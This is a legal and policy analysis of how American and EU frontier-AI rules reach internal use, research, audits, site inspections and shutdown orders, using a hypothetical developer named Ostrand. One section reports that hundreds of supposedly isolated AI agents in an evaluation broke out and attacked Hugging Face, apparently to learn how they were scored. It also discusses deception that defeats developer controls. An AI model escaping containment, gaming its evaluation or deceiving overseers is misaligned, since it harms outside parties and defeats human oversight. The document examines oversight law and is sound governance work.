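In the United States, a developer may have to register before training a model. According to Kwon and Casper, New York's RAISE Act requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. California has no register, but the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would impose a duty similar to New York's nationwide, with a penalty of $10,000 for each day without a current statement.

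The FRONTIER Act would also require Ostrand to explain in its safety framework how it protects unreleased weights. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers the "storage" of a model as well as its use, so it includes a finished model that is stored but not yet in use. But the bill defines a foundation model as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", which arguably excludes a half-trained model. A court would probably read that definition broadly, since a duty to register before developing a model would make little sense if it began only when the model was in use.

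### What "deploy" means

Ostrand next sends the model to its testing firm. Under the American texts, this isn't deployment, so Ostrand doesn't have to publish a report first. The FRONTIER Act defines deployment as making a frontier model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, but excludes giving a third party the model for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating it. California's definition has the same exception. Both definitions are narrower than everyday engineering usage, in which Ostrand might already have "deployed" the model several times by this point.

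The exception is sensible because, without it, a developer would have to publish its safety findings before outside testers could help produce them. It also allows for government testing. AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that asks developers to voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release. That access would also be for evaluation.

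Early access for customers is harder to classify. Ten companies that follow a test plan and report faults are evaluating the model. But if 200 companies pay to use a "preview" in their daily work and occasionally send comments, their primary purpose is to use the model. Neither text specifies whose purpose counts or how many users are too many, and the developer makes the initial classification.

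The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "third party", so it's unclear whether Ostrand's subsidiary is one. If the subsidiary only fine-tunes the model for Ostrand, the exception for development applies. If it uses the model to run its own sales department, Ostrand has arguably deployed the model to a separate company. Another reading is that the group is using its own model internally, in which case no public report is due.

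### Use by Ostrand's staff

California's SB 53 gives large frontier developers, such as Ostrand, separate duties for internal use. According to Kwon and Casper, the RAISE Act's provisions are nearly identical.

- The developer's published safety framework must describe how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.
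- The developer must review its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it "extensively" inside the company.
- Every quarter, it must send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of risks from internal use.
- A report of a serious incident must state whether the incident involved internal use.

Neither law defines "extensively". Suppose 900 of Ostrand's staff use the new model to summarise meetings, while two engineers let it rewrite the software that controls training runs. A test based on the number of users would cover the meeting summaries but miss the engineers' use, which is much more dangerous. It would be better to base the test on what the model is allowed to do, but the company currently chooses its own test.

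New York's law also covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A model on general sale will almost certainly meet that condition, but one that Ostrand trains and uses entirely elsewhere may not, so the limit matters most for internal use. Kwon and Casper wrote in January 2026, before New York's March amendments brought the act closer to California's wording, so some details may have changed since. Illinois's SB 315 shares California's definition of a frontier model, but the two states' duties for internal use may still differ.

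The FRONTIER Act drops the word "extensively", so a large developer would have to explain in its framework how it decides whether to "internally utilize" a model at all. This would close the gap in the state laws, although a developer has to use a model a little before it can assess it. The bill would also require summaries of internal-use risks every three months, unless the developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce agreed on another schedule. If Ostrand counts as very large, the licensed outside body that assesses it would have to cover internal use as well as release.

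These federal duties might replace the state ones or add to them, depending on what happens to the bill's clause barring such state duties. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Representative Trahan released a summary of a change that would preserve state laws that are more protective, but did not release the full text.

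### A company with nothing to sell

Internal-use duties depend on a company's sales, even though they concern models that the company keeps to itself. California's duties and the quarterly summaries in the federal FRONTIER Act apply only to large developers. Under the federal bill, a laboratory that spent heavily and sold nothing would still have to report serious incidents, but it would not have to summarize how it used its models.

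The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't cover a laboratory that keeps its models in-house, because the U.S. House text applies only to entities that offer their technology to third parties. A company could build the world's most capable model, use it only for research or trading shares, and have no duty under the Act to be able to shut it down.

Ostrand's position is less clear because it already sells other models. The bill defines a covered entity partly by whether it offers systems to third parties, but it defines a covered technology only by the cost of the computing power used to develop it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) instead applies the third-party condition to the systems themselves. The shutdown duty applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity", so if revenue from a released model makes Ostrand a covered entity, the duty could also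 apply to that model's unreleased successor. The sponsors could settle this by stating that the duty applies to every covered technology the company operates.

### Does European law cover a model that stays in-house?

The EU AI Act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines a model with the software and tools needed to use it. A provider "places on the market" a system or a general-purpose model by first making it available on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. It "puts into service" a system by supplying it for first use, to somebody else or "for own use in the Union". The Act applies to providers that do either of these things with a system, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. This omission matters for Ostrand because the systemic-risk duties fall on models.

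The Act does not explicitly cover internal use, but Pistillo sets out four readings of its scope that would include it.

- A developer that lets its own staff in the EU use a system has put the system into service for its own use.
- "Placing on the market" can include making a system available for the developer's own business, since a commercial activity need not involve a sale.
- The Act covers "deployers" located in the EU and defines a deployer as anyone using a system under its own authority, which could describe the developer or its staff.
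- The Act covers companies outside the EU if somebody uses their system's output inside it, and that output could be research results sent to a European office.

If 40 of Ostrand's engineers work in Dublin and use the new model there, the first and third readings apply easily. If only American staff use the model but send its results to Dublin, the fourth may apply. If neither the model nor its output reaches Europe, none of the four readings applies.

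The second reading is the weakest. Pistillo accepts that it strains the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and removes most of the difference between that phrase and "putting into service". The Commission's guidelines give it some support, because they list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

The main argument against coverage is that all four readings are primarily about systems rather than models, and a system used only by staff may create few duties. Pistillo responds by citing the Act's Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Staff can do little with weights alone, so almost any useful internal model will be part of a system. Pistillo adds that the opposite result would be perverse, because the Act would cover weaker models inside a company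 and exempt the most capable ones.

But the same recital contains an exception, which the memorandum quotes only in a footnote. The duties for models don't apply when a company uses its own model only for internal work, as long as nothing it supplies to outsiders depends on that work and nobody's rights are affected. A recital can't override the Act's articles, but the basis for coverage also comes from this recital, so it would be hard to rely on that part and dismiss the exception.

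Internal use alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model is covered. If Ostrand's staff used the model only to summarise meetings, it would probably be exempt. Using it to sort job applications would affect people's rights, and using it to keep the customer service running would probably be essential to a product. Pistillo regards the question as open. Ostrand can avoid most of this uncertainty for its new model, because it intends to release it and the duties for that model begin during development anyway, but the uncertainty remains for a model it never means to sell.

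### When the model helps to build its successor

Ostrand's researchers now use the new model to write training code and choose experiments for the next one. American law treats this like any other internal use. In Europe, the work might count as exempt research.

The AI Act has two research exemptions. Article 2(8) exempts work on a model before anyone puts it into use, such as the experiments at the start of Ostrand's project. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems "specifically developed" and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Only Article 2(6) could exempt a model that is already doing research for its developer.

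Pistillo reads Article 2(6) narrowly. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither, so the memorandum borrows a similar distinction from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research means work in controlled conditions on less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up a production process. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to behave deceptively in order to study deception would be exempt, but a model that improves the company's training methods would not.

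Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Some purely scientific projects, such as the particle collider at CERN, are enormous, so scale is a poor test of purpose. Scientific research is a much broader category under the EU's data-protection law, and includes privately funded work and technological development. A discovery made out of curiosity may also later become part of a product.

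Ostrand would still have difficulty using the exemption, because it built the model as a general-purpose product, which doesn't easily fit "specifically developed" and "sole purpose". Since Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", Ostrand could put its general model inside a system built only for science and claim that the system was exempt. Pistillo leaves open whether this would work, but on the narrow reading, designing the company's next product wouldn't count as science anyway.

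### Release

The state laws require Ostrand to publish its report by the time it deploys the model, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same. The Act would let Ostrand delay publication if it deployed the model confidentially for security reasons, provided that the Under Secretary received the report by the time of deployment. In Europe, signatories of the Code of Practice must have a detailed report on the model when they place it on the market.

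| Step | California and New York | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | No duty specific to them | No duty specific to them | Exempt as research before use |
| Training run | New York registration | Registration; framework covers security of weights | Notification and risk assessment if the model is for the EU market |
| Outside testing | No public report | No public report | Risk assessment continues |
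| Staff use | Review before "extensive" use; quarterly summary | Review before internal use; quarterly summary | Covered if the model is for the EU market; otherwise disputed |
| Building the next model | Same as staff use | Same as staff use | Same as staff use; science exemption unlikely to help |
| Release | Public report | Public report | Full model duties |

The duty to report serious incidents doesn't wait for release under any of these rules, though the definition of an incident varies.

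### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper compared the European rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps. The laws are unclear about whether internal use triggers duties. The laws require models to be assessed at fixed points, although internal systems change continuously. Regulators also can't find out for themselves which internal systems exist.

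| Law | Does it cover internal use? | When must the developer reassess? | What can officials see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, through "own use" | When capabilities change materially, in the developer's judgment | A general safety framework; a detailed report only once the model is on the market |
| SB 53 | Yes, but "extensive" use is undefined | Quarterly summaries and a yearly framework review | Summaries; incident reports within 15 days |
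| RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined term | Quarterly summaries and a yearly framework review | Summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; a register of developers |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Enforcement starts only on release | Yearly updates to Congress | Code, data and weights, if officials know whom to ask |

Kwon and Casper illustrate the second gap with a system that its developer assesses in January and then changes every day in February. By March the system may be much more capable, but if the developer considers each change minor, none requires a new disclosure. A released product changes in more distinct steps, because customers expect stable versions. An internal tool can also go from an experiment to something staff need every day without a clear deployment date.

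The third gap is that officials need to know about a model's training compute and use to establish that the law applies, but may have no power to demand those facts until it does. New York's register helps identify developers, but it doesn't list their internal models.

The FRONTIER Act, which came six months after the paper, would do better on all three points for a very large developer. Its licensed assessor would have access to internal records and systems, and would have seven days to report any model change that invalidated an earlier finding. For other large developers, the bill would add a yearly audit of whether the company follows its own framework. The government would still learn about internal risks mainly through the company's summaries.

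### When a test gets out

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast reports that the test used an unreleased OpenAI model, and quotes the company's statement that the break-in "occurred during an internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation was scored.

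Both federal bills exclude some conduct during tests. Developers test whether a model will resist being switched off so that they can discover that behaviour in the laboratory. If they had to report every such discovery as an incident, they would have a reason to test less.

The AI Kill Switch Act has the broader exclusion. An event counts as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The U.S. House copy of the bill is dated 13 July, more than a week before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the drafters probably did not write the exclusion with it in mind.

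OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of a structured test. It would not qualify as red-teaming, which the bill says must take place "in a controlled environment", because Hugging Face's live systems were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" or require a controlled environment for it. Whether the episode falls under that term may depend on whether an event is classified by where it began or where it happened. Classifying it by where it happened is more sensible, since Hugging Face suffered a real break-in whatever the agents' instructions were.

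If the exclusion didn't apply, the breach would still have to fit one of the bill's categories. The most likely is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. OpenAI had prompted the models to exploit weaknesses, but presumably not Hugging Face's, and METR's finding about the scoring suggests that the agents had a different goal from the one OpenAI set. That would probably be enough to fit the category. The model's unreleased status might also be an obstacle, depending on how a court read the words about a covered entity's technology.

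The FRONTIER Act has a narrower exclusion. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and only one mentions testing. Under that one, a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls doesn't count if it occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit such behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to elicit exploitation of computer systems, so the exclusion wouldn't apply unless the test was also designed to elicit deception of OpenAI.

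The bill's category for "loss of control" has no exclusion for testing and doesn't require the model to be on sale. If the model had taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train, OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so the company could argue that its agents were following instructions against the wrong target. That argument would be weak, because hundreds of agents had left an environment meant to contain them.

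OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the incident once it had good reason to believe one had occurred. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It disclosed the breach the next day. A legal deadline wouldn't have made this disclosure faster, but it would have made reporting mandatory.

California's law was already in force when the breach happened. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there are no reports that this one did. The law's deception category has no such condition, so whether OpenAI had to report the breach in California may depend on whether the agents deceived the company in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act removes the injury condition,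 and that matters more for an incident like this one than the Act's testing exclusion does.

In a safe test, unlike in the July breach, the model stays within systems that the developer has permission to test. Neither federal exclusion refers directly to this difference. An exclusion limited to those systems would protect ordinary red-teaming without covering a break-in at another company.

### Should research be exempt?

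Many research projects fail, and most pose no danger. If Ostrand had to assess and document each experiment on its research cluster, it would run fewer of them, including experiments that make models safer. Kwon and Casper accept that overly strict rules could discourage useful work. Some safety research also requires creating models with dangerous tendencies under controlled conditions, and a rule that treated those models like products could stop that research.

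A broader argument is that the law should regulate the uses of AI, because that is where the public encounters it. AI Central found that several policies from May and June 2026 distinguished between development and deployment. The draft Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from regulating model development but let them regulate deployment. Colorado replaced its AI law with a narrower one focused on deployment. The White House order on early access put no binding limits on development.

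The argument against separating use from development is that they are often the same activity. When Ostrand's model writes training code, it is doing paid work for the company and helping to create a more capable model. Kwon and Casper note that internal use comes before release and affects which models the public gets and how soon. Hugging Face was attacked by an unreleased model and wasn't a customer for it, so a law covering only customers' use would not have protected it. By July, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had moved away from a clean division between use and development. Their bill has duties for internal use and would let the government suspend development in an emergency.

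There is a good case for exempting experiments from public reports and formal reviews, which are a heavy burden for work that may last a week. The case is weak for exempting them from securing the weights and reporting break-outs, because a stolen or escaped model can do the same harm whether its developer was doing science or building a product. A laboratory would have to report only if a model broke out.

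## How far into the premises do audit, inspection and shutdown powers reach?

A law can cover Ostrand without giving anyone the right to enter its buildings. Most of the duties described so far require the company to write a document and publish it or send it to an official. A power to check those documents is separate, and it can extend to records, the model, the computer systems, the staff or the buildings. Access to one of these doesn't include access to the others, so an official who is allowed to question Ostrand's engineers about a training run may still have no right to enter the hall where it took place.

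California and New York don't require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others describes California's approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own precautions and public bodies check their claims. The report also concludes that California needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment.

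### Auditors in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require an audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Each year the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls. So none of the three state laws gives an outside auditor a right to see anything at Ostrand before 2028.

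Ostrand would choose and pay the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before its signature, says that neither side may have a financial interest in the other beyond the fee, and that the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must receive the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted ones. But the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The on-site requirement keeps documents from leaving the building and doesn't entitle the auditor to inspect the rest of it.

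An auditor who wanted to see the campus would have to argue that a visit was reasonably necessary, and could make a good case for some duties. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires a developer's safety framework to cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. An auditor can't tell from a written policy whether a technician could walk out with a disk, so would have reason to visit both the campus and the research cluster. An auditor checking that Ostrand published a report on time would have no such reason.

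Staff can also report what happens on the premises, and someone who works there every day may notice problems that a yearly auditor would miss. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates to the employee who raised the concern. Covered employees can also call a hotline run by the state attorney general.

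### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo a yearly audit on terms close to those in Illinois. The U.S. House of Representatives text gives the auditor access to staff and systems as well as records. Very large developers would also have to give access to a licensed verifier, an outside body that assesses them continuously.

According to the sponsors' summary, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the verifier would have access to unredacted records "at any time". The bill's access clause omits those words and requires "timely access upon request" to the materials, records, staff, systems and other information that the verifier reasonably needs. Ostrand might find it easier to give the verifier a desk and a permanent login, but this wording would also allow it to answer each request within a reasonable time. The clause provides no clear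 basis for an unannounced visit to the campus at night.

Neither access clause mentions buildings. The more natural reading is that Ostrand must let the verifier examine its systems somehow, and can offer remote access where that is enough. But "systems" might include the racks of chips, and a verifier could learn some things only by seeing them. Ostrand's security conditions for the verifier must be "narrowly tailored", and the verifier's report must describe any material limit on its access, so an official reading it would learn if the verifier had never seen the campus.

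The government would depend heavily on these private bodies. A verifier would report at least every six months, and the Under Secretary of Commerce could demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident. Officials could also ask for the unredacted assessment and its supporting materials. The bill does not give officials the power to enter a laboratory themselves.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Representative Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November 2026 and thought a combined bill might reach a floor vote in December. No hearing is known to have taken place. Democrats will control both houses from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so the terms of access may change if someone reintroduces the bill. If the bill passed as written, its bar on state duties might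 end Illinois's audits before the first one began.

### Access by promise

Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily promised access to outside evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, commits the company to embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported that month in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. "Embedded" suggests that evaluators would work inside the company with continuing access, which is more than any American law now requires. But the pledges as reported don't specify which systems or sites the evaluators could see, or whether a company could end the arrangement after a bad finding.

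In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) still described outside evaluators as something the laboratories "say they want" and named none who had started work. Bogen, who leads AI governance work at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, argues that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour without other tools to back them up. Her objection applies more to the pledges than to the FRONTIER Act, which would require a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

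The White House accord of 29 September, which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with President Trump, is also voluntary. Its measures include having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). External auditors have only the access that the company agrees to give, and a company's signature does not give the government power to inspect it. No completed audit under the accord was publicly known by early December.

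### Governments that ask for the model

The European Commission has been able to use its powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. These powers extend to information and to the model itself. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from the provider. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if those aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts for the evaluation and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Article 93 then lets it require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that refuses access up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

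None of those three articles includes a right to enter premises. Ostrand could satisfy an Article 92 request from its headquarters without an official visiting the campus, which is outside the EU anyway.

The rules may differ for an AI system, such as a chatbot that Ostrand builds on its own model. Under Article 75 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission's AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over such systems. Under the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, those powers include unannounced on-site inspections and entry to business premises. The AI Office might therefore be able to inspect Ostrand's Dublin office because of the chatbot, although it could not do so because of the model alone. This is an inference from reading the two regulations together, and the Act's articles on models remain the more direct source of power over the models Ostrand trains.

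The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in the US House on 10 November, would also give a government access to models. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. Developers could generally release a model only if they followed the NSA's recommendations, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Representative Josh Gottheimer, one of the sponsors, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace such reviews.

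### Orders to stop

An order to stop work can affect a site that no official may enter. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order could stop a training run at Ostrand's campus, its researchers' experiments with the model, and the service it sells from the cloud regions.

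The Secretary could start with a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days and needs only a preliminary determination. Ostrand would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from that request to decide. If both used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time but must make a new finding for each renewal.

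The order binds Ostrand's affiliates and anyone else who knows about it and helps Ostrand do what it prohibits. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also applies to modified versions of the model and to later models that Ostrand trains largely on that model's outputs. Breaking the order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who breaks it wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Checking compliance would be harder, because the emergency powers apply to every frontier developer but only very large ones would have a licensed verifier. A laboratory that spends enormous sums but has almost no sales could receive an order to stop training even if it had neither a verifier nor a yearly auditor. The Attorney General could seek a court injunction, but would first have to show that the laboratory had violated the order or was about to.

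Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could respond to a covered incident by ordering a company to take measures such as stopping inference, cutting off users or shutting the technology down. The measures must be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the weights and its monitoring data, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed the order. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Secretary would then verify compliance by "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". Telemetry here means data that the machines send automatically about what they are doing.

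On-site inspection is therefore one of several options, and an official could choose telemetry instead. The duty to verify also begins only "upon a confirmation", so on a literal reading, a company that ignored the order and confirmed nothing would not trigger that duty. The Secretary could still issue subpoenas, open an investigation and impose penalties of up to $20 million a day. It would be simpler to let the inspection begin as soon as the deadline for obeying the order had passed.

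### Inspectors with a different subject

The AI data-centre moratorium bill, S. 4214, gives officials the broadest right to visit buildings but focuses least on what the machines compute. Under the Senate text, the Secretary of Energy could use subpoenas, written questions and inspections to check compliance with the building ban and the accuracy of reports on topics including energy, water and wages. The Secretary could also make future permits depend on compliance, which would put pressure on a company that refused entry.

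An inspector at Ostrand's campus could look for new construction and read the electricity and water meters. The bill would not entitle the inspector to test a model, or to read a training log unless it helped show that the site developed AI "at scale" and so came under the ban. The bill sets no terms for notice, inspection hours or warrants.

| Law, bill or promise | Who looks | At what | Entry to buildings | When |
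|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor hired by the developer | Materials needed to check compliance | Possible if reasonably necessary | Yearly from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Auditor hired by the developer | Records, staff, systems | Possible if reasonably necessary | Yearly |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Licensed verifier, in addition to the auditor | Unredacted records, staff, systems | Not specified | On request |
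| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Evidence that a company obeyed an order | Yes, as one option | After the company confirms |
| S. 4214 | Energy Department | Construction, energy, water, wages | Yes | No limit stated |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Commission or its experts | Documents, model, source code | No | On request, if the Act's conditions are met |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Model, training information, safety tests | No such power reported | Before release |
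| White House accord | Internal and external auditors | Safety | As the company agrees | As the company agrees |

### What the US Constitution allows

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a federal workplace-safety inspector asked to see the working area of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. The law allowed inspections at reasonable times, but the owner refused because the inspector had no warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the owner but made the warrant fairly easy to get, since the agency didn't need evidence of a violation if it had chosen the business under a general, neutral inspection plan.

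In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police found stolen vehicles during a warrantless inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard. The Supreme Court allowed the inspection because vehicle dismantling was a closely regulated industry, whose owners can expect less privacy. Such inspections must still meet three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must adequately substitute for a warrant by telling owners that inspections will happen and limiting their time, place and scope.

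The Court read the exception narrowly in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). A city ordinance required hotels to show their guest records to police on demand, and a hotelier who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Court struck the ordinance down because hotels could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they had to comply. It noted that it had treated only four industries as closely regulated: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It declined to add hotels, partly because running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to public welfare.

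No court is known to have decided whether an AI laboratory is a closely regulated business, so what follows is an inference from these cases. Ostrand would probably count as an ordinary business today, because the laws that apply to it are recent and mostly require disclosure. The Court declined to treat even hotels as closely regulated, though they had long needed licences.

The government would have a serious counterargument. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld warrantless mine inspections, the Court rejected the idea that only industries with a long history of regulation could qualify. It gave nuclear power as an example of a new industry with enormous potential safety problems. A laboratory whose agents have broken into another company fits the "clear and significant risk" description better than a hotel does. A federal law with registration, licensed verifiers and emergency orders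 would strengthen the argument.

Even then, neither inspection clause looks detailed enough to satisfy *Burger*. S. 4214 only lists "conducting inspections", and the AI Kill Switch Act sets no limits on the time or scope of a visit. A court could still uphold both clauses by reading them to require a warrant when the owner refuses entry.

Needing a warrant wouldn't be a great obstacle. The Energy Department could get warrants by inspecting all large AI data centres in rotation, and an official checking a shutdown order would already have an incident to cite as grounds for one. In a true emergency, officials can enter without a warrant. The constitutional limit would mainly prevent visits at an official's whim, and neither bill needs such visits to achieve its purpose.

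Demands for documents instead raise the issue in *Patel*, which is whether a company can get a review before it has to comply. A subpoena normally meets that requirement because the company can challenge it in court first. The FRONTIER Act would let officials request a verifier's unredacted report and supporting materials, but its list of violations that carry penalties omits the clause requiring compliance with such requests. The Attorney General would therefore probably have to seek an injunction against a company that refused, and the court would review the demand before the company had to comply.

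The Fourth Amendment generally doesn't restrict private auditors. But in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests by private railways because the government had done so much to encourage them. If the law requires Ostrand to admit a verifier that reports to the government, that verifier might also count as acting for the government.

### Rented buildings, secrets and shared machines

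The FRONTIER Act places the duty to provide access on the developer. Ostrand can admit a verifier to its own campus but not to the cloud company's data halls. For its two rented regions, Ostrand could provide logs and remote access to the machines it uses, but any further access would depend on its contract with the cloud company. A government inspector would need that company's consent or a separate warrant. The landlord of the building that houses the research cluster could show an inspector the power supply but generally couldn't consent to a search of Ostrand's locked racks.

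Emergency orders avoid some of this difficulty. A cloud company that knew about a FRONTIER Act order would itself violate the order if it helped Ostrand run the suspended model. The AI Kill Switch Act has no equivalent clause. An order under that bill binds the company that receives it, so the Secretary might need to send a separate order to a cloud company that sold the same model and itself met the bill's tests.

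Protecting trade secrets can also limit an audit. An auditor who can't copy a training log can't analyse it elsewhere with other tools, and may have to trust software that Ostrand supplies. But a copy of the log, or worse, of the weights, would give thieves another target. Reviewing the material on Ostrand's premises is a reasonable compromise if the auditor can bring its own tools and has enough time. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, nonpublic information that companies submit is exempt from freedom-of-information laws. S. 4214 has no confidentiality clause, although an inspector checking a cooling system could easily learn how many chips a company has and how it arranges them.

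In the cloud regions, the same equipment may serve Ostrand one hour and a hospital the next, so cutting power to a hall would stop both. The two federal bills on frontier models therefore allow narrower measures. A FRONTIER Act order can apply to particular users, purposes or means of access. When writing rules under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and could require a company to be able to slow a model down or move users to an earlier version.

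A visit is also weak evidence that a model has stopped running. If Ostrand's model has one trillion total parameters and stores each in one byte, the weights take 1,000 GB. Two eight-chip H100 servers together have 1,280 GB of memory, enough to hold a working copy. The campus has 12,500 such servers, and an inspector walking past them couldn't tell which two were running the model. Telemetry and network logs would be much more informative if they covered every machine. The inspector could help most by checking that they did, for instance by comparing the servers in the hall with those in the logs.

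## How do chemical, air-pollution and nuclear rules separate a site from a process?

Long before anyone proposed inspecting data centres, regulators of chemical plants, air pollution and nuclear material had to decide where a regulated place or activity ends. Some of their rules start from an activity and cover any equipment used in it, while others start from a piece of land. The arms-control treaties use several nested levels. Companies have tried to stay outside some of these definitions, and courts have ruled on their attempts.

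### Equipment that belongs to a process

OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, regulates highly hazardous chemicals under 29 CFR 1910.119, which applies to a "process" that involves at least a listed quantity of a listed chemical, or at least 10,000 pounds of certain flammable gases or liquids in one location. eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the government's online copy of the rule, defines a process as any activity involving such a chemical, including making it, storing it or moving it around the site. Interconnected vessels count as a single process, as do separate vessels placed so that such a chemical could be involved in a release.

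Suppose two tanks each hold 6,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia, for which the threshold is 10,000 pounds. If a pipe joins them, they form one process with 12,000 pounds and the rule applies. If they stand at opposite ends of a large site with no pipe between them, the rule covers neither.

The rule defines a "facility" as the buildings, containers or equipment that contain a process, so the process determines the facility's boundary. Its contractor duties similarly apply to firms that do maintenance or specialist work on or next to a covered process, but not to cleaners or caterers. The employer must also review any change to the process before making it, except replacing a part with one that meets the same specification. A similar duty would suit the internal AI systems that Kwon and Casper describe, which can change every day, though someone would have to define a like-for-like replacement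 in software.

In September 2012, a boiler exploded at a refinery in Wynnewood, Oklahoma, after too much natural gas entered its firebox, and two employees died. The boiler contained no highly hazardous chemicals, but a pipeline connected it to two units that did. OSHA cited the refinery's owner under the rule. The owner argued that a vessel without the chemicals couldn't be part of the process.

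In *Scalia v. Wynnewood Refining* (2020), the Tenth Circuit upheld the citations by two votes to one. The majority relied on the words "any activity involving", which don't require every vessel in the activity to contain the chemical. The owner also argued that an interconnected vessel should count only if it posed a risk of a catastrophic release. The majority rejected this because, grammatically, the words about a potential release apply only to separate vessels, so OSHA doesn't have to prove that risk for interconnected ones.

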